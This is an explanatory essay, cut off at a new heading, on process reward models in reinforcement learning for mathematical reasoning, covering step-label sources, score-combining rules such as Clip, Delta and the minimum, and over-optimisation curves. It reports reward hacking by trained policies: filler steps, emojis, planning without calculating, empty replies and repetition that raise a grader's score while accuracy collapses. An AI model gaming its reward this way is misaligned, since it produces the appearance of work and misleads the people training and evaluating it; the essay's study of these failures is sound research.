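# Over-optimisation of step-by-step rewards: when a model learns to satisfy its training scaffold instead of reasoning

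## Step rewards and two ways a model can come to lean on them

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to teach language models tasks that take several steps, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes out a solution, a grader assigns it a reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded solutions more likely. The simplest graders look only at the final answer. Researchers have also tried denser signals: a score for each intermediate step, a hint in the prompt, feedback between attempts, or a teacher model that has seen the worked solution. These signals form a scaffold that is present during training but absent when people use the model. They can speed up learning, but the model can also learn to satisfy them instead of solving the problem. Over-optimisation is training past the point where increases in the score come with better true performance.

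### One problem, two attempts

We can introduce the vocabulary with a school algebra problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14.

The language model being trained is called the policy. Given the problem and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A rollout is one complete solution that the policy writes during training. Suppose rollout A reaches the correct answer, 14, in five steps. Rollout B has the same first three steps, but the policy then fails to double the 7 when multiplying out a bracket and ends with 7. An outcome reward is a single reward for the whole rollout, here 1 for A and 0 for B.

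Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns such rewards into updates by comparing a group of rollouts that the policy writes for the same problem. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage therefore measures only how the rollout did relative to the rest of its group. The update makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If A and B are the whole group, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A's advantage is +1 and B's is −1.

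Every token of B receives that same −1, including those in the three correct steps. This is the credit-assignment problem, and Lightman and colleagues argue that it gets worse as problems get harder. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so learning that one more failed provides little information. Step labels show how much of the solution was correct and where it went wrong.

Under GRPO, outcome rewards also provide no learning signal when every rollout in a group fails. If both rollouts had failed, each reward would have equalled the average and both advantages would have been zero. Only GRPO's penalty for drifting away from a reference model would still have influenced the policy. If the policy solves a problem one time in a hundred, all eight rollouts in a group will fail about 92% of the time. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) counted how often their models earned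 no reward at all on a problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter model initially earned none on 45.6% of problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and on 82.9% in the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO training reduced those shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share on DAPO-MATH fell only from 79.2% to 77.5%.

Step rewards address both weaknesses. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model trained to score each step for correctness or for the chance of eventual success. The training algorithm credits each step with a return, normally the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO for step rewards that normalises the scores across the group before adding them up, then uses each step's return directly as its advantage. The table applies that rule to A and B, with invented PRM scores of 0.9 for a sound step and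 0.1 for a bad one.

| Step | Rollout A | Score | Advantage | Rollout B | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numerator x, denominator 3x − 7 | 0.9 | +2.5 | The same | 0.9 | −2.5 |
| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.9 | +2.0 | The same | 0.9 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.9 | +1.5 | The same | 0.9 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.9 | +1.0 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.1 | −4.0 |
| 5 | x = 14 | 0.9 | +0.5 | x = 7 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

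The heaviest penalty now falls on the step with the slip. The blame is still imperfectly placed, because each step is scored by the sum of rewards from that point onward, so the sound opening steps of B are also penalised for what came after them. But the signal varies within a rollout, and it still separates rollouts when every answer is wrong, since one that fails at step 4 will usually outscore one that fails at step 2. Agrawal and colleagues use the PRM only for groups where every answer is wrong and use the answer checker for the rest. They report average accuracy gains of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger across six benchmarks.

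### Where the step labels come from

A PRM is only as good as the labels it learns from, and nobody has an easy, exact way to check whether a step of ordinary written reasoning is right.

The earliest approach was to have people label the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators a grade-school word problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement or a move that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The team discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous, and kept 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

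Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI did this on a much larger scale. Their labellers marked steps positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases, and stopped at the first error. This produced PRM800K, a public dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers chose solutions with wrong answers that their current PRM rated highly, since the PRM must have scored at least one step in each wrongly. When their finished PRM picked the best of many candidate solutions, it reached the right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, ahead of both majority voting and a reward model trained on final answers. However, they did not use the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result shows that a PRM can choose well among solutions from a fixed model, which is easier than grading a policy that changes in response to the grades.

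Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. To label a step, they had a language model finish the solution from that step several times and checked the final answers. A "soft" label is the fraction of continuations that succeed. A "hard" label is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise, so it can mark a bad step as good. For example, if the model continues eight times from the bad fourth step of rollout B, it might answer 7 in seven continuations but reread the problem in the other and recover the correct answer, 14. The soft label would then be a sensible 0.125, but the hard label would be 1.

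Something like this seems to have happened in practice. On 160 hand-labelled steps, the hard labels agreed with human judgement 86% of the time with four continuations. Agreement then fell as the number of continuations grew, which Wang and colleagues attributed to false positives. They found that using hard labels made no substantial difference to their PRM's performance as a verifier, so they trained it on them for convenience. The training labels were probably somewhat worse than those in the 86% test, because they were built with eight continuations from a much smaller model. Even so, reinforcement learning with the step rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for a learned outcome reward.

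Step labels are still noisy in newer work. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) uses continuation sampling to train models to write software tests, and its human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 labels, or about 10%. Other work has a language model judge each step directly. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching documents, reports 84% agreement between its judge and human reviewers. When a frontier model audited the judge, the two models agreed at 0.82 on answer steps but only 0.12 on reasoning steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although reasoning steps made up just a tenth of the audit.

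Even a mechanical proof checker makes its own kinds of mistakes. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a formal language whose software accepts or rejects proofs line by line. In one example, the solution correctly states that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation writes the library theorem's name in a form that the installed version does not accept, so the correct step gets the label "incorrect".

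Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that some step labels record whether a step is locally correct, while others estimate how much it contributes to eventual success. These two measures can easily disagree. A restatement of the problem is correct but makes no progress, and a wrong step may still have a fair chance of leading to success if the model that continues the solution tends to catch the error. A policy trained on either kind of score has some room to earn reward without reasoning better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concludes more generally that a PRM, because it is a learned judge, reintroduces at the step level the vulnerability to gaming that programmatic answer checks had removed for outcomes.

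### A score the model never reads, and an input it does

Discussions of this subject often treat two quite different failures as one. What separates them is where the training signal enters.

When the signal is a step reward, it enters through the objective. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, write the quantity that training maximises as the expected value of

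α · Σ r(q, steps so far) + Correct(q, s) − β · log[π(s | q) / π_ref(s | q)]

Here q is the question, s is the solution, r is the step reward, Correct is the outcome reward, and the last term is the penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref. The weights α and β scale the step rewards and the penalty, respectively. The policy π(s | q) conditions only on the question. The step reward r affects the parameter updates during training, but it is never an input to the model, so switching the PRM off after training does not change what the model writes.

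Gaming occurs when the policy learns to produce a feature that the PRM scores highly but that improves neither the reasoning nor the answer. The habit is stored in the model's parameters, so it remains wherever the model is used. It shows up when a more reliable grader marks the same rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues found that when they optimised a combined PRM score directly, the score rose while the answer checker's verdicts stayed flat.

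A model can also come to rely on hints. During training it computes π(s | q, h), where the hint h might be the first lines of a solution or a message from a verifier saying that the last attempt was wrong. After deployment it has to compute π(s | q), a different task that training may never have rewarded. The model can fail at this task even if it reasons honestly and never games the reward. For example, it may make excellent use of the message "step 4 is wrong" but never have learned to find the error in step 4 unaided.

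Almost any model does worse without a hint, so scaffold dependence is the extra accuracy a model loses when the training signal is removed, compared with a similar model trained without that signal. Suppose a hint-trained model solves 80% of a test set with hints and 50% without, while the comparison model solves 70% and 55%. The hint-trained model loses 30 points and the comparison model loses 15, so the dependence is 15 points. A model with this much dependence can still be the better one to deploy. If the hint-trained model had scored 90% and 60%, its dependence would still be 15 points, but it would outperform the comparison model both with and without hints.

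The two failures therefore need different tests. Removing the PRM does not change the output, so it cannot detect gaming. An independent grader cannot detect dependence by marking rollouts written with the hint in place, because the model may be solving those problems properly.

Some developers keep a PRM running after training, to pick the best of many samples or to steer a search, and Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate application from training. Removing such a scorer may well lower the system's accuracy, but the policy itself is unchanged and still doesn't take the scores as input. The choice of scorer also matters. Before reinforcement learning, selecting MATH answers with the PRM of Wang and colleagues gave higher accuracy than simple majority voting (37.3% against 35.1%). After the policy had trained on that PRM's scores, majority voting did better (42.3% against 41.1%). The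 researchers suggest that the policy had improved beyond the PRM's ability to judge it, but the same pattern would appear if the policy had learned to game the PRM, so these figures don't show which explanation is right.

Training from an informed teacher falls between the two cases. In on-policy self-distillation, for instance, the student writes its own rollout, and a copy of the same model that has been shown the reference solution supplies the target for each token. The student is never given the solution, so it loses no input at deployment. But it is imitating a teacher that was given the answer, 14. That teacher has little need to hesitate or to check the answer by substituting it back into the fraction, so the student may learn to write with the teacher's confidence without having the information that justified it.

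### What would count as checking one's own work

Most of these methods are used in the hope that the model will take over the scaffold's job, so that the scaffold can be removed. Internalised verification here means that a model detects its own errors without an outside signal, in a way that changes the answer. Rollout B shows what this would involve. The model writes x = 7, substitutes it back, gets 7/14 rather than 2/5, returns to the bracket and ends with 14. To establish that a model has this ability, an experimenter needs to give it solutions with errors in known places, without a scorer or hint, and count how often it ends up with the right answer. The experimenter also needs the same count on correct solutions, because a model that treats every step as wrong would flag every error too.

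A high process score does not show that a model can catch its own errors. Gao and colleagues trained a model whose solution to a sequence problem continued with steps consisting of an emoji or the word "nothing", and it received a return of 146.42. A correct final answer is not enough evidence either, because the model may have made no errors, or may have made one and reached the right answer by luck. Uesato and colleagues had people read solutions with correct final answers, and for one model trained on final answers, an estimated 12.4% of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. That estimate is rough, ranging from 2.1% if both raters had to spot the mistake to 22.8% if one was enough.

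The words "let me check" are even weaker evidence. A policy can learn to write them because they were common in its training text or because a PRM scored them well. If rollout A included them, followed by a correct substitution of 14 into the fraction, the passage would read like verification even though the answer would have been 14 without it. What matters is whether rollout B's answer would have stayed at 7 if the model had not stopped to check.

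## How step scores are combined, and what each way of combining pays for

A PRM scores each step of a solution, and the training algorithm normally adds up the scores. The policy controls both how many steps it writes and what they contain, so the rule for combining the scores determines which kind of gaming increases the reward.

### One padded solution under three rules

In an invented example, a correct solution has five steps, which the PRM scores at 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Adding 1 for the correct answer gives a total of 5.78. A second solution gets the same five step scores but reaches a wrong answer, followed by twenty filler steps of a word or two each, which the PRM scores at 0.15 apiece. The filler adds 3.00, so the wrong solution gets the higher total, 7.78.

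The PRM gives each filler step a poor score, 0.15, which is not obviously a mistake, but the score is still positive, so adding it raises the total. Increasing the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 5 would not fix this, because the wrong solution could still overtake the correct one with 34 filler steps instead of seven. The policy could also pad a correct solution and collect both the answer reward and the filler rewards.

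Two other rules stop padding from raising the reward. Clip, proposed by Gao and colleagues, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a sound step scores 0 and a filler step scores −0.75. The other rule, from *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), gives a solution the score of its worst step. The table applies all three rules to the two solutions, and to an empty one-line reply that the PRM scores at 1.0 because it contains no mistake. Figures in brackets exclude the reward for the answer.

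| Solution | Sum | Clip | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, five steps | 5.78 (4.78) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.93 (0.93) |
| Wrong, with twenty filler steps | 7.78 (7.78) | −15.00 (−15.00) | 0.15 (0.15) |
| Empty one-line reply | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |

With the answer reward, both Clip and the minimum rank the correct solution first. Without it, the sum rewards writing more steps, while the minimum rewards an empty reply because each further step may lower the worst score. Clip without the answer reward gives an empty reply the same score as a perfect solution. Both padding and empty replies have appeared in policies during training.

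### What happened when the scores were summed

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a second network to predict returns. They trained their PRM from the same model on hard labels like those of Wang and colleagues, with eight continuations per step. They gave a reward of 5 for a correct final answer and added the step scores without scaling them.

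The starting model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Training on the answer reward alone raised this to 30.6%. When the researchers added the summed step scores to this reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the data, and solutions became longer, with more steps.

The solution with a return of 146.42 opened with five steps that read like the headings of a plan, such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula". They scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and the invented example uses those five scores. They added up to only 4.78, so almost all of the return came from the later steps. By the end, the PRM was giving 0.20 to an emoji, 0.12 to "ready" and 0.13 to "nothing". The policy was therefore gaming the PRM both with high-scoring steps that did no mathematics and with a long tail of low-scoring ones.

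To check that the scoring rule was responsible, the researchers took a solution to a word problem about sharing out baseball cards and padded it by hand. One version added nonsense steps such as "Step done." at the end, another repeated a middle step, and a third repeated the final sentence. Summing the step scores gave the first two versions far higher returns than the original.

In the same test, the version with the repeated final sentence scored higher than the original under two common remedies, once it had enough repetitions. The first remedy averages the step scores instead of summing them, but the average still rises when the policy repeats a sentence that scores above it. The second subtracts a penalty for each step, but an extra step still raises the total whenever its score exceeds the penalty.

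Gao and colleagues also tried normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does. Normalisation subtracts an average, so low-scoring filler lowers the total reward, but a repeated step that scores above the average still raises it. Accuracy held at 29.7% after the second pass through the data, then fell to 12.4% by the fifth. The table of advantages for rollouts A and B in the previous section uses the same normalisation, so the fine-grained credit shown there came with an incentive to pad.

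### Clip and Delta

Clip gives step k the reward

min(p(k) − η, 0)

where p(k) is the PRM's score for the step and η is the threshold. No step can earn more than zero, so the policy gains nothing by adding steps and loses something whenever it adds a poor one.

Gao and colleagues' second rule, Delta, works by subtraction. For a solution with K steps, the rewards are

- p(k) − p(k+1) for each step before the second-to-last;
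- p(K−1) for the second-to-last step;
- 0 for the last step, which the answer reward already covers.

When the algorithm adds these up, every score in the sum except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first remains. For the correct solution in the example, the sum is (0.98 − 0.97) + (0.97 − 0.96) + (0.96 − 0.94) + 0.94 + 0, which is 0.98. The padded solution also comes to 0.98, however much filler it contains. With the answer reward, the totals are 1.98 for the correct solution, 0.98 for the padded one and 0 for the empty reply, because its only step is also its last.

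Delta still uses every step's score, because the training algorithm credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward. The Delta rewards from step k onward sum to p(k), so each step's return is its own score plus the answer reward. Later steps affect that return only through the answer. Delta removes the gain from padding but doesn't penalise it, while Clip penalises poor padding. The two can be combined, with Clip applied first.

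| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 |
| Answer only | 30.58 |
| Answer + summed scores, after one pass | 11.16 |
| Answer + normalised scores, after five passes | 12.36 |
| Answer + Clip | 30.30 |
| Answer + Delta | 30.68 |
| Answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

Both rules prevented the collapse, but neither added much to training on answers alone. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Relative to answer-only training, combining Clip and Delta changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the model always chose its most probable next token. When the model sampled its answers at random, accuracy always rose, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

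### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The padding problem is older than language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal, rewarding it for getting closer but not penalising it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, because it gained reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal and lost none on the other half. Filler steps raise the total reward in the same way, because each one adds to it and nothing subtracts that amount later.

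Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards are safe from this. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns every state a number called its potential. For a language model, a state is the question plus the steps so far. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), who apply the method in *Linking Process to Outcome*, write the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ as

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

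where Φ is the potential and γ is a discount on later rewards, which they set to 1. If the cyclist's potential is minus its distance from the goal, it loses on the way out exactly what it gained on the way in, and a full lap earns nothing.

The theorem guarantees that any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it. Over a whole solution, the intermediate potentials again cancel, so the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the starting potential. Every solution to a question has the same starting potential. If all finished solutions also have the same final potential, such as zero, the extra reward shifts every total by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. This holds even if the potentials are poor estimates of progress.

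The guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, and a real training run stops well before reaching that. Badly chosen potentials can slow learning. Shaping also keeps any faults in the original reward, so if that reward credits a right answer reached by bad reasoning, the shaped one does too. When the algorithm credits each step with the full sum of later rewards, shaping subtracts the same amount, the potential of the current state, from the credit for every candidate next step. It can then make the training signal less noisy, but it can't create a lasting preference for one step over another.

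Delta also cancels terms, as shaping does, but it subtracts in the opposite direction and leaves each step with credit for its own score. This can change which step is best. Suppose one step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 40% of the time, while another scores 0.5 and does so 60% of the time. If a correct answer is worth 1, the expected returns under Delta are 1.3 and 1.1, so training favours the less successful step. Shaping would favour the other one. With Gao and colleagues' weight of 5 for a correct answer, the returns become 2.9 and 3.5, and training under Delta also favours the more successful step. Delta therefore limits how much a policy can gain from the PRM's mistakes, and the weight on the answer determines how often those mistakes matter.

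In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues (2024) take a related approach, scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success, as measured by having a separate model finish the solution. Restating the problem therefore earns roughly nothing. The theorem applies if training credits each step with the sum of all later changes and the final value is fixed, because this is potential-based shaping. If training credits a step only with its own change, the scores can express preferences among steps, as in Delta, and the guarantee no longer holds.

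### Paying for the worst step

When people use a PRM to pick the best of many finished solutions, they usually rank each solution by its lowest step score, since one bad step can ruin a derivation. In training, they usually add the scores. Cheng and colleagues started from this mismatch, and their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training as well.

PURE gives every step of a solution up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst step's score, and every later step a return of zero. The earlier steps get the worst step's score because they led to it, and the later steps get zero because they cannot change the minimum score.

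The implementation keeps the ordinary code for adding up rewards and changes only the rewards that go into it. It replaces each score r(i) with

r*(i) = r(i) · exp(−r(i)/T) / Σ exp(−r(j)/T)

The fraction is a weight that grows as the score falls, and the weights in a solution add up to 1. As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step, and the sum of the transformed rewards becomes the lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1, which approximates this. For the correct solution in the earlier example, the transformed rewards add up to about 0.95 instead of 0.93, because the five scores are close enough to share the weight. For the padded solution, nearly all the weight falls on the filler, and the total is 0.15.

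In one of their training examples, the policy was rotating a complex number and wrote three steps of planning, followed by six steps of working that contained errors. Under summation, the planning steps received advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps received negative advantages. This kind of update makes the policy more likely to plan and less likely to calculate. Under the minimum, all nine advantages were negative, with the largest penalty on the first incorrect step.

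The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM they had trained on the human labels in PRM800K. With summed scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the average score of the policy trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With the minimum step score, training was still stable after 200 training steps, and runs that used the PRM matched the accuracy of answer-only training on MATH problems in about 30% as many training steps.

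The minimum did not end the gaming, though. When the PRM was the only source of reward, the process score rose at step 270 while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run without verified answers. They describe three forms of gaming, each with a different cause:

- **Planning without solving.** Summed scores reward planning steps and penalise the calculations after them. Asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, one policy wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never put in a number.
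- **Writing everything as one step.** This came from the baseline, the average that the algorithm subtracts to see whether a response did better than others. An early version subtracted an average step reward once for every step. If that average is 0.3 and two responses both total 0.9, a three-step response ends at 0 and a one-step response at 0.6. The PRM's software split steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. The researchers fixed this by computing the baseline per token.
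- **Saying nothing.** The policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or sent an empty response. This is the last row of the earlier table, and it is where training on the PRM alone eventually ended up.

Cheng and colleagues call the empty replies inevitable with current PRMs, which process text from left to right and score each step without information about whether anything follows it. That seems too strong as a claim about PRM training in general, because a rule that gives no reward to a response without a final answer would block empty replies even on problems whose right answer is unknown. But the policy could then write a short wrong answer, and the PRM would have to detect that it was wrong.

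Training can collapse even when a checker verifies the final answers. In a separate run, the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores while training Qwen2.5-7B with both kinds of reward. For the first 360 training steps, only incorrect responses were overlong or highly repetitive. At step 361, some responses marked correct by the checker also began to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. By step 365, after five updates, reward and accuracy had collapsed. The checker rewarded these responses because their answers were correct, and the PRM did not penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it. The researchers then tried giving no reward to responses with repeated strings of text. This helped little, since the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the measure of repetition missed.

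### How much a few verified answers add

PURE's best-known result is that combining the PRM with verified answers for 10% of the problems beats either signal alone. Cheng and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way averages 53.3% over five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for the PRM alone and 48.3% for training with answers to every problem. However, the five scores they list for the PRM-only model average 48.3%, not 49.3%.

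Nearly all of this lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The combined model solved 33 of them, and the other two models solved 24 each. Those nine extra problems add 22.5 points to its AMC23 score and 4.5 points to its five-benchmark average. On the other four benchmarks, the combined model averages 46.0%, against 45.3% for answer-only training and 45.4% for the PRM alone. The researchers also saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the best of the ten from each run. Because the scores are noisy, this favours lucky results, and one lucky answer on AMC23 adds 2.5 points.

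The other two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, give better support for the combination. Without AMC23, the combination beats the PRM alone by about 2.5 points and answer-only training by about 3.4 points on both models. These gains are smaller than the headline gain but appear across several benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues later ran PURE on a different set of training problems. Their version solved 70% of AMC23 both with and without verified answers, so the earlier jump on that test did not recur. Verified answers did raise the score on MATH problems from 76.0% to 82.4%, and on Minerva Math, a set of technical problems, from 30.8% to 40.0%. The two sets of experiments suggest that checking some answers helps a policy trained on step scores, but that the gain is closer to a few points than to the earlier jump on AMC23.

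### Tying step scores to the outcome

If verified answers limit how much a model can exploit the step scores, a designer can go further and use the scores only where the answers give no training signal. VeriGate, by Agrawal and colleagues, uses the PRM only for groups where every answer is wrong.

When the PRM is on, VeriGate sums the scores from each step onward, subtracts the group's mean sum and divides by the standard deviation of the group's sums. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every sum in the group, or multiplying every sum by the same positive factor, doesn't change the resulting advantages. A policy therefore gains nothing from a stylistic habit that raises every sum in the group equally.

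Padding, however, shifts returns unevenly. Suppose a group contains two wrong solutions with the five scores from the earlier example, one of them followed by the twenty filler steps. The average return over all 30 steps is about 2.5. The padded solution's first five steps all have returns well above that, and its first four filler steps, starting at 3.00, are also above it. The last two steps of the unpadded solution fall below the average only because few or no steps follow them. Training on this group would encourage padding. The gate protects against this by excluding the PRM whenever at least one rollout in the group gets the answer right.

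The researchers' own comparisons on the 1.5-billion-parameter model support this reading. The table averages their scores over six benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Product of all step scores, no gate | 10.0 |
| Product of all step scores, with gate | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without its gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without summing later scores | 25.3 |
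| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Adding the gate to the product rule improves results by almost 17 points. With the gate in place, choosing between the product and VeriGate's sums makes a difference of about one point. Agrawal and colleagues also tried mixing the answer reward into every step score on every problem, but found no consistent benefit.

VeriGate's gains over ordinary GRPO are smaller than the reported 20% and 12% suggest, because those figures average the relative improvement on each benchmark. In percentage points, the average rises by 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. More than two-thirds of the larger model's 12% comes from AIME-24, a set of 30 competition problems, where solving one more problem raised accuracy from 6.67% to 10.00%. On the smaller model, VeriGate is 1.2 points ahead of Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only answers and averages 26.6%.

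VeriGate relies on the PRM being informative on problems where the policy never succeeds. Those are mostly hard problems, and Agrawal and colleagues found that their PRM's scores matched correctness much less well on harder test sets. In one experiment, they trained only on problems that the model had failed completely. VeriGate's policy and one trained on the product of the step scores both earned almost no reward for correct answers, averaging 0.016 and 0.017 respectively. A second PRM, not used in training, gave VeriGate's solutions a score of 0.14 and the product policy's solutions 0.03. This suggests that VeriGate's policy was less closely fitted to the quirks of the training PRM, but the second PRM is also a learned model, so its scores may be unreliable too.

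In Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), Zhang and colleagues link the step scores to the outcome when they train the reward model. The model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first wrong one, given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that all T steps of a solution are right is then the product of 1 − h(t) over those steps. CRM trains the model to make this product high for solutions with correct answers and low for the rest, and to locate the first error. The reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards in a solution add up to the logarithm of the product.

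The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. If we treat the scores in the earlier example as values of 1 − h, the correct solution totals −0.23 and the padded one −38.2. The empty reply, with a score of 1.0, totals 0 and ranks first again. The formula doesn't prevent this, so CRM has to learn to give such replies a high probability of error.

Zhang and colleagues derive these rewards from potential-based shaping, where the potential is the log probability that the solution is correct so far. But the shaping theorem offers little protection when training has no verified answers. The original reward is then zero everywhere, so the whole incentive comes from the final potential, which is the reward model's estimate that the solution is correct. The policy is therefore optimising a learned score, which it can game wherever the estimate is wrong.

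When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an ordinary PRM's scores, the reward rose while the responses became repetitive and accuracy fell. Training with CRM stayed stable. Without verified answers, CRM averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for their run of PURE and 36.9% for the ordinary PRM. CRM solved eight more problems than PURE on two AIME competition sets of 30 problems each. Those eight account for about 70% of its lead, so the size of the lead is uncertain. With verified answers, CRM reached 49.7% and PURE 46.7%.

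CRM also needs some labels that mark the first error. Without any, its accuracy at picking the best of 128 solutions to MATH problems was 38.2%. Accuracy rose to 47.6% with labels for a tenth of the wrong solutions, and to 56.6% with labels for all of them.

CRM makes a more basic assumption when it defines a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer. Rollout B from the previous section could still recover if the policy checked its answer of 7 and corrected it to 14. CRM's training data would count that solution as correct, which pushes the model to treat the slip at step 4 as sound. If CRM does detect the slip, the policy can never regain the reward it lost there. PURE has the same limitation, since the slip sets the minimum and every step after it has a return of zero. Under either rule, only the reward for a verified answer gives the policy an incentive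 to correct a mistake it has already written down.

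## What process reward models miss, and what training does with the gaps

Rules such as Clip and the minimum remove the reward for padding, but they cannot correct a wrong score. If a PRM scores a false step highly, training under any of these rules can make that step more common. The damage depends on which errors the PRM misses and how far training pushes the policy towards them.

### The over-optimisation curve

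In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true performance changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label pairs of responses to everyday instructions, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies on a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the score used in training kept climbing.

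For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their data. (This β is not the penalty weight from the first section.) The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π_init. The divergence is the average of log[π(response) / π_init(response)] over responses sampled from the trained policy. It is zero before training. A divergence of 7.4 means that a typical response from the trained policy is about 1,600 times as likely under that policy as under the starting policy.

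The curve has a single peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero and the gain is β times d. The gain falls to zero at e times that distance, and beyond it the policy is worse than when it started. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gain of 1.36, and returns to its starting level at 54.6. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20.1 and raises the gain there to 1.79. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could use the same α for every size of reward model, with a smaller β for larger ones, so a larger reward model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

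Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random mistakes in the scorer can't easily explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so quality still rises. A fall must have another cause, most plausibly errors that cluster in the kind of response that training reinforces. By this reasoning, randomly mislabelled steps in a PRM's training data would mostly slow a policy's improvement. They would do more harm if they shared a pattern that the policy could learn to produce.

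*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits the curve for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

The formula is harder to apply to step rewards because it describes a single score for a whole response, while the outcome with step rewards also depends on how the algorithm combines the scores. Cheng and colleagues' policies, for example, collapsed much sooner when the algorithm summed the step scores than when it took their minimum. Any fitted α and β would thus describe the PRM and the combining rule together.

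KL divergence is also a poor guide to how much a policy's behaviour has changed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. If the starting policy wrote a certain empty reply once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that always writes that reply has a KL divergence of only 9.2, although it no longer solves anything. The formula also has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails near the start of training. Comparing two scores during training does carry over, and it is easier in mathematics because a program can check the final answers without a gold model.

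### Which edits change a PRM's score

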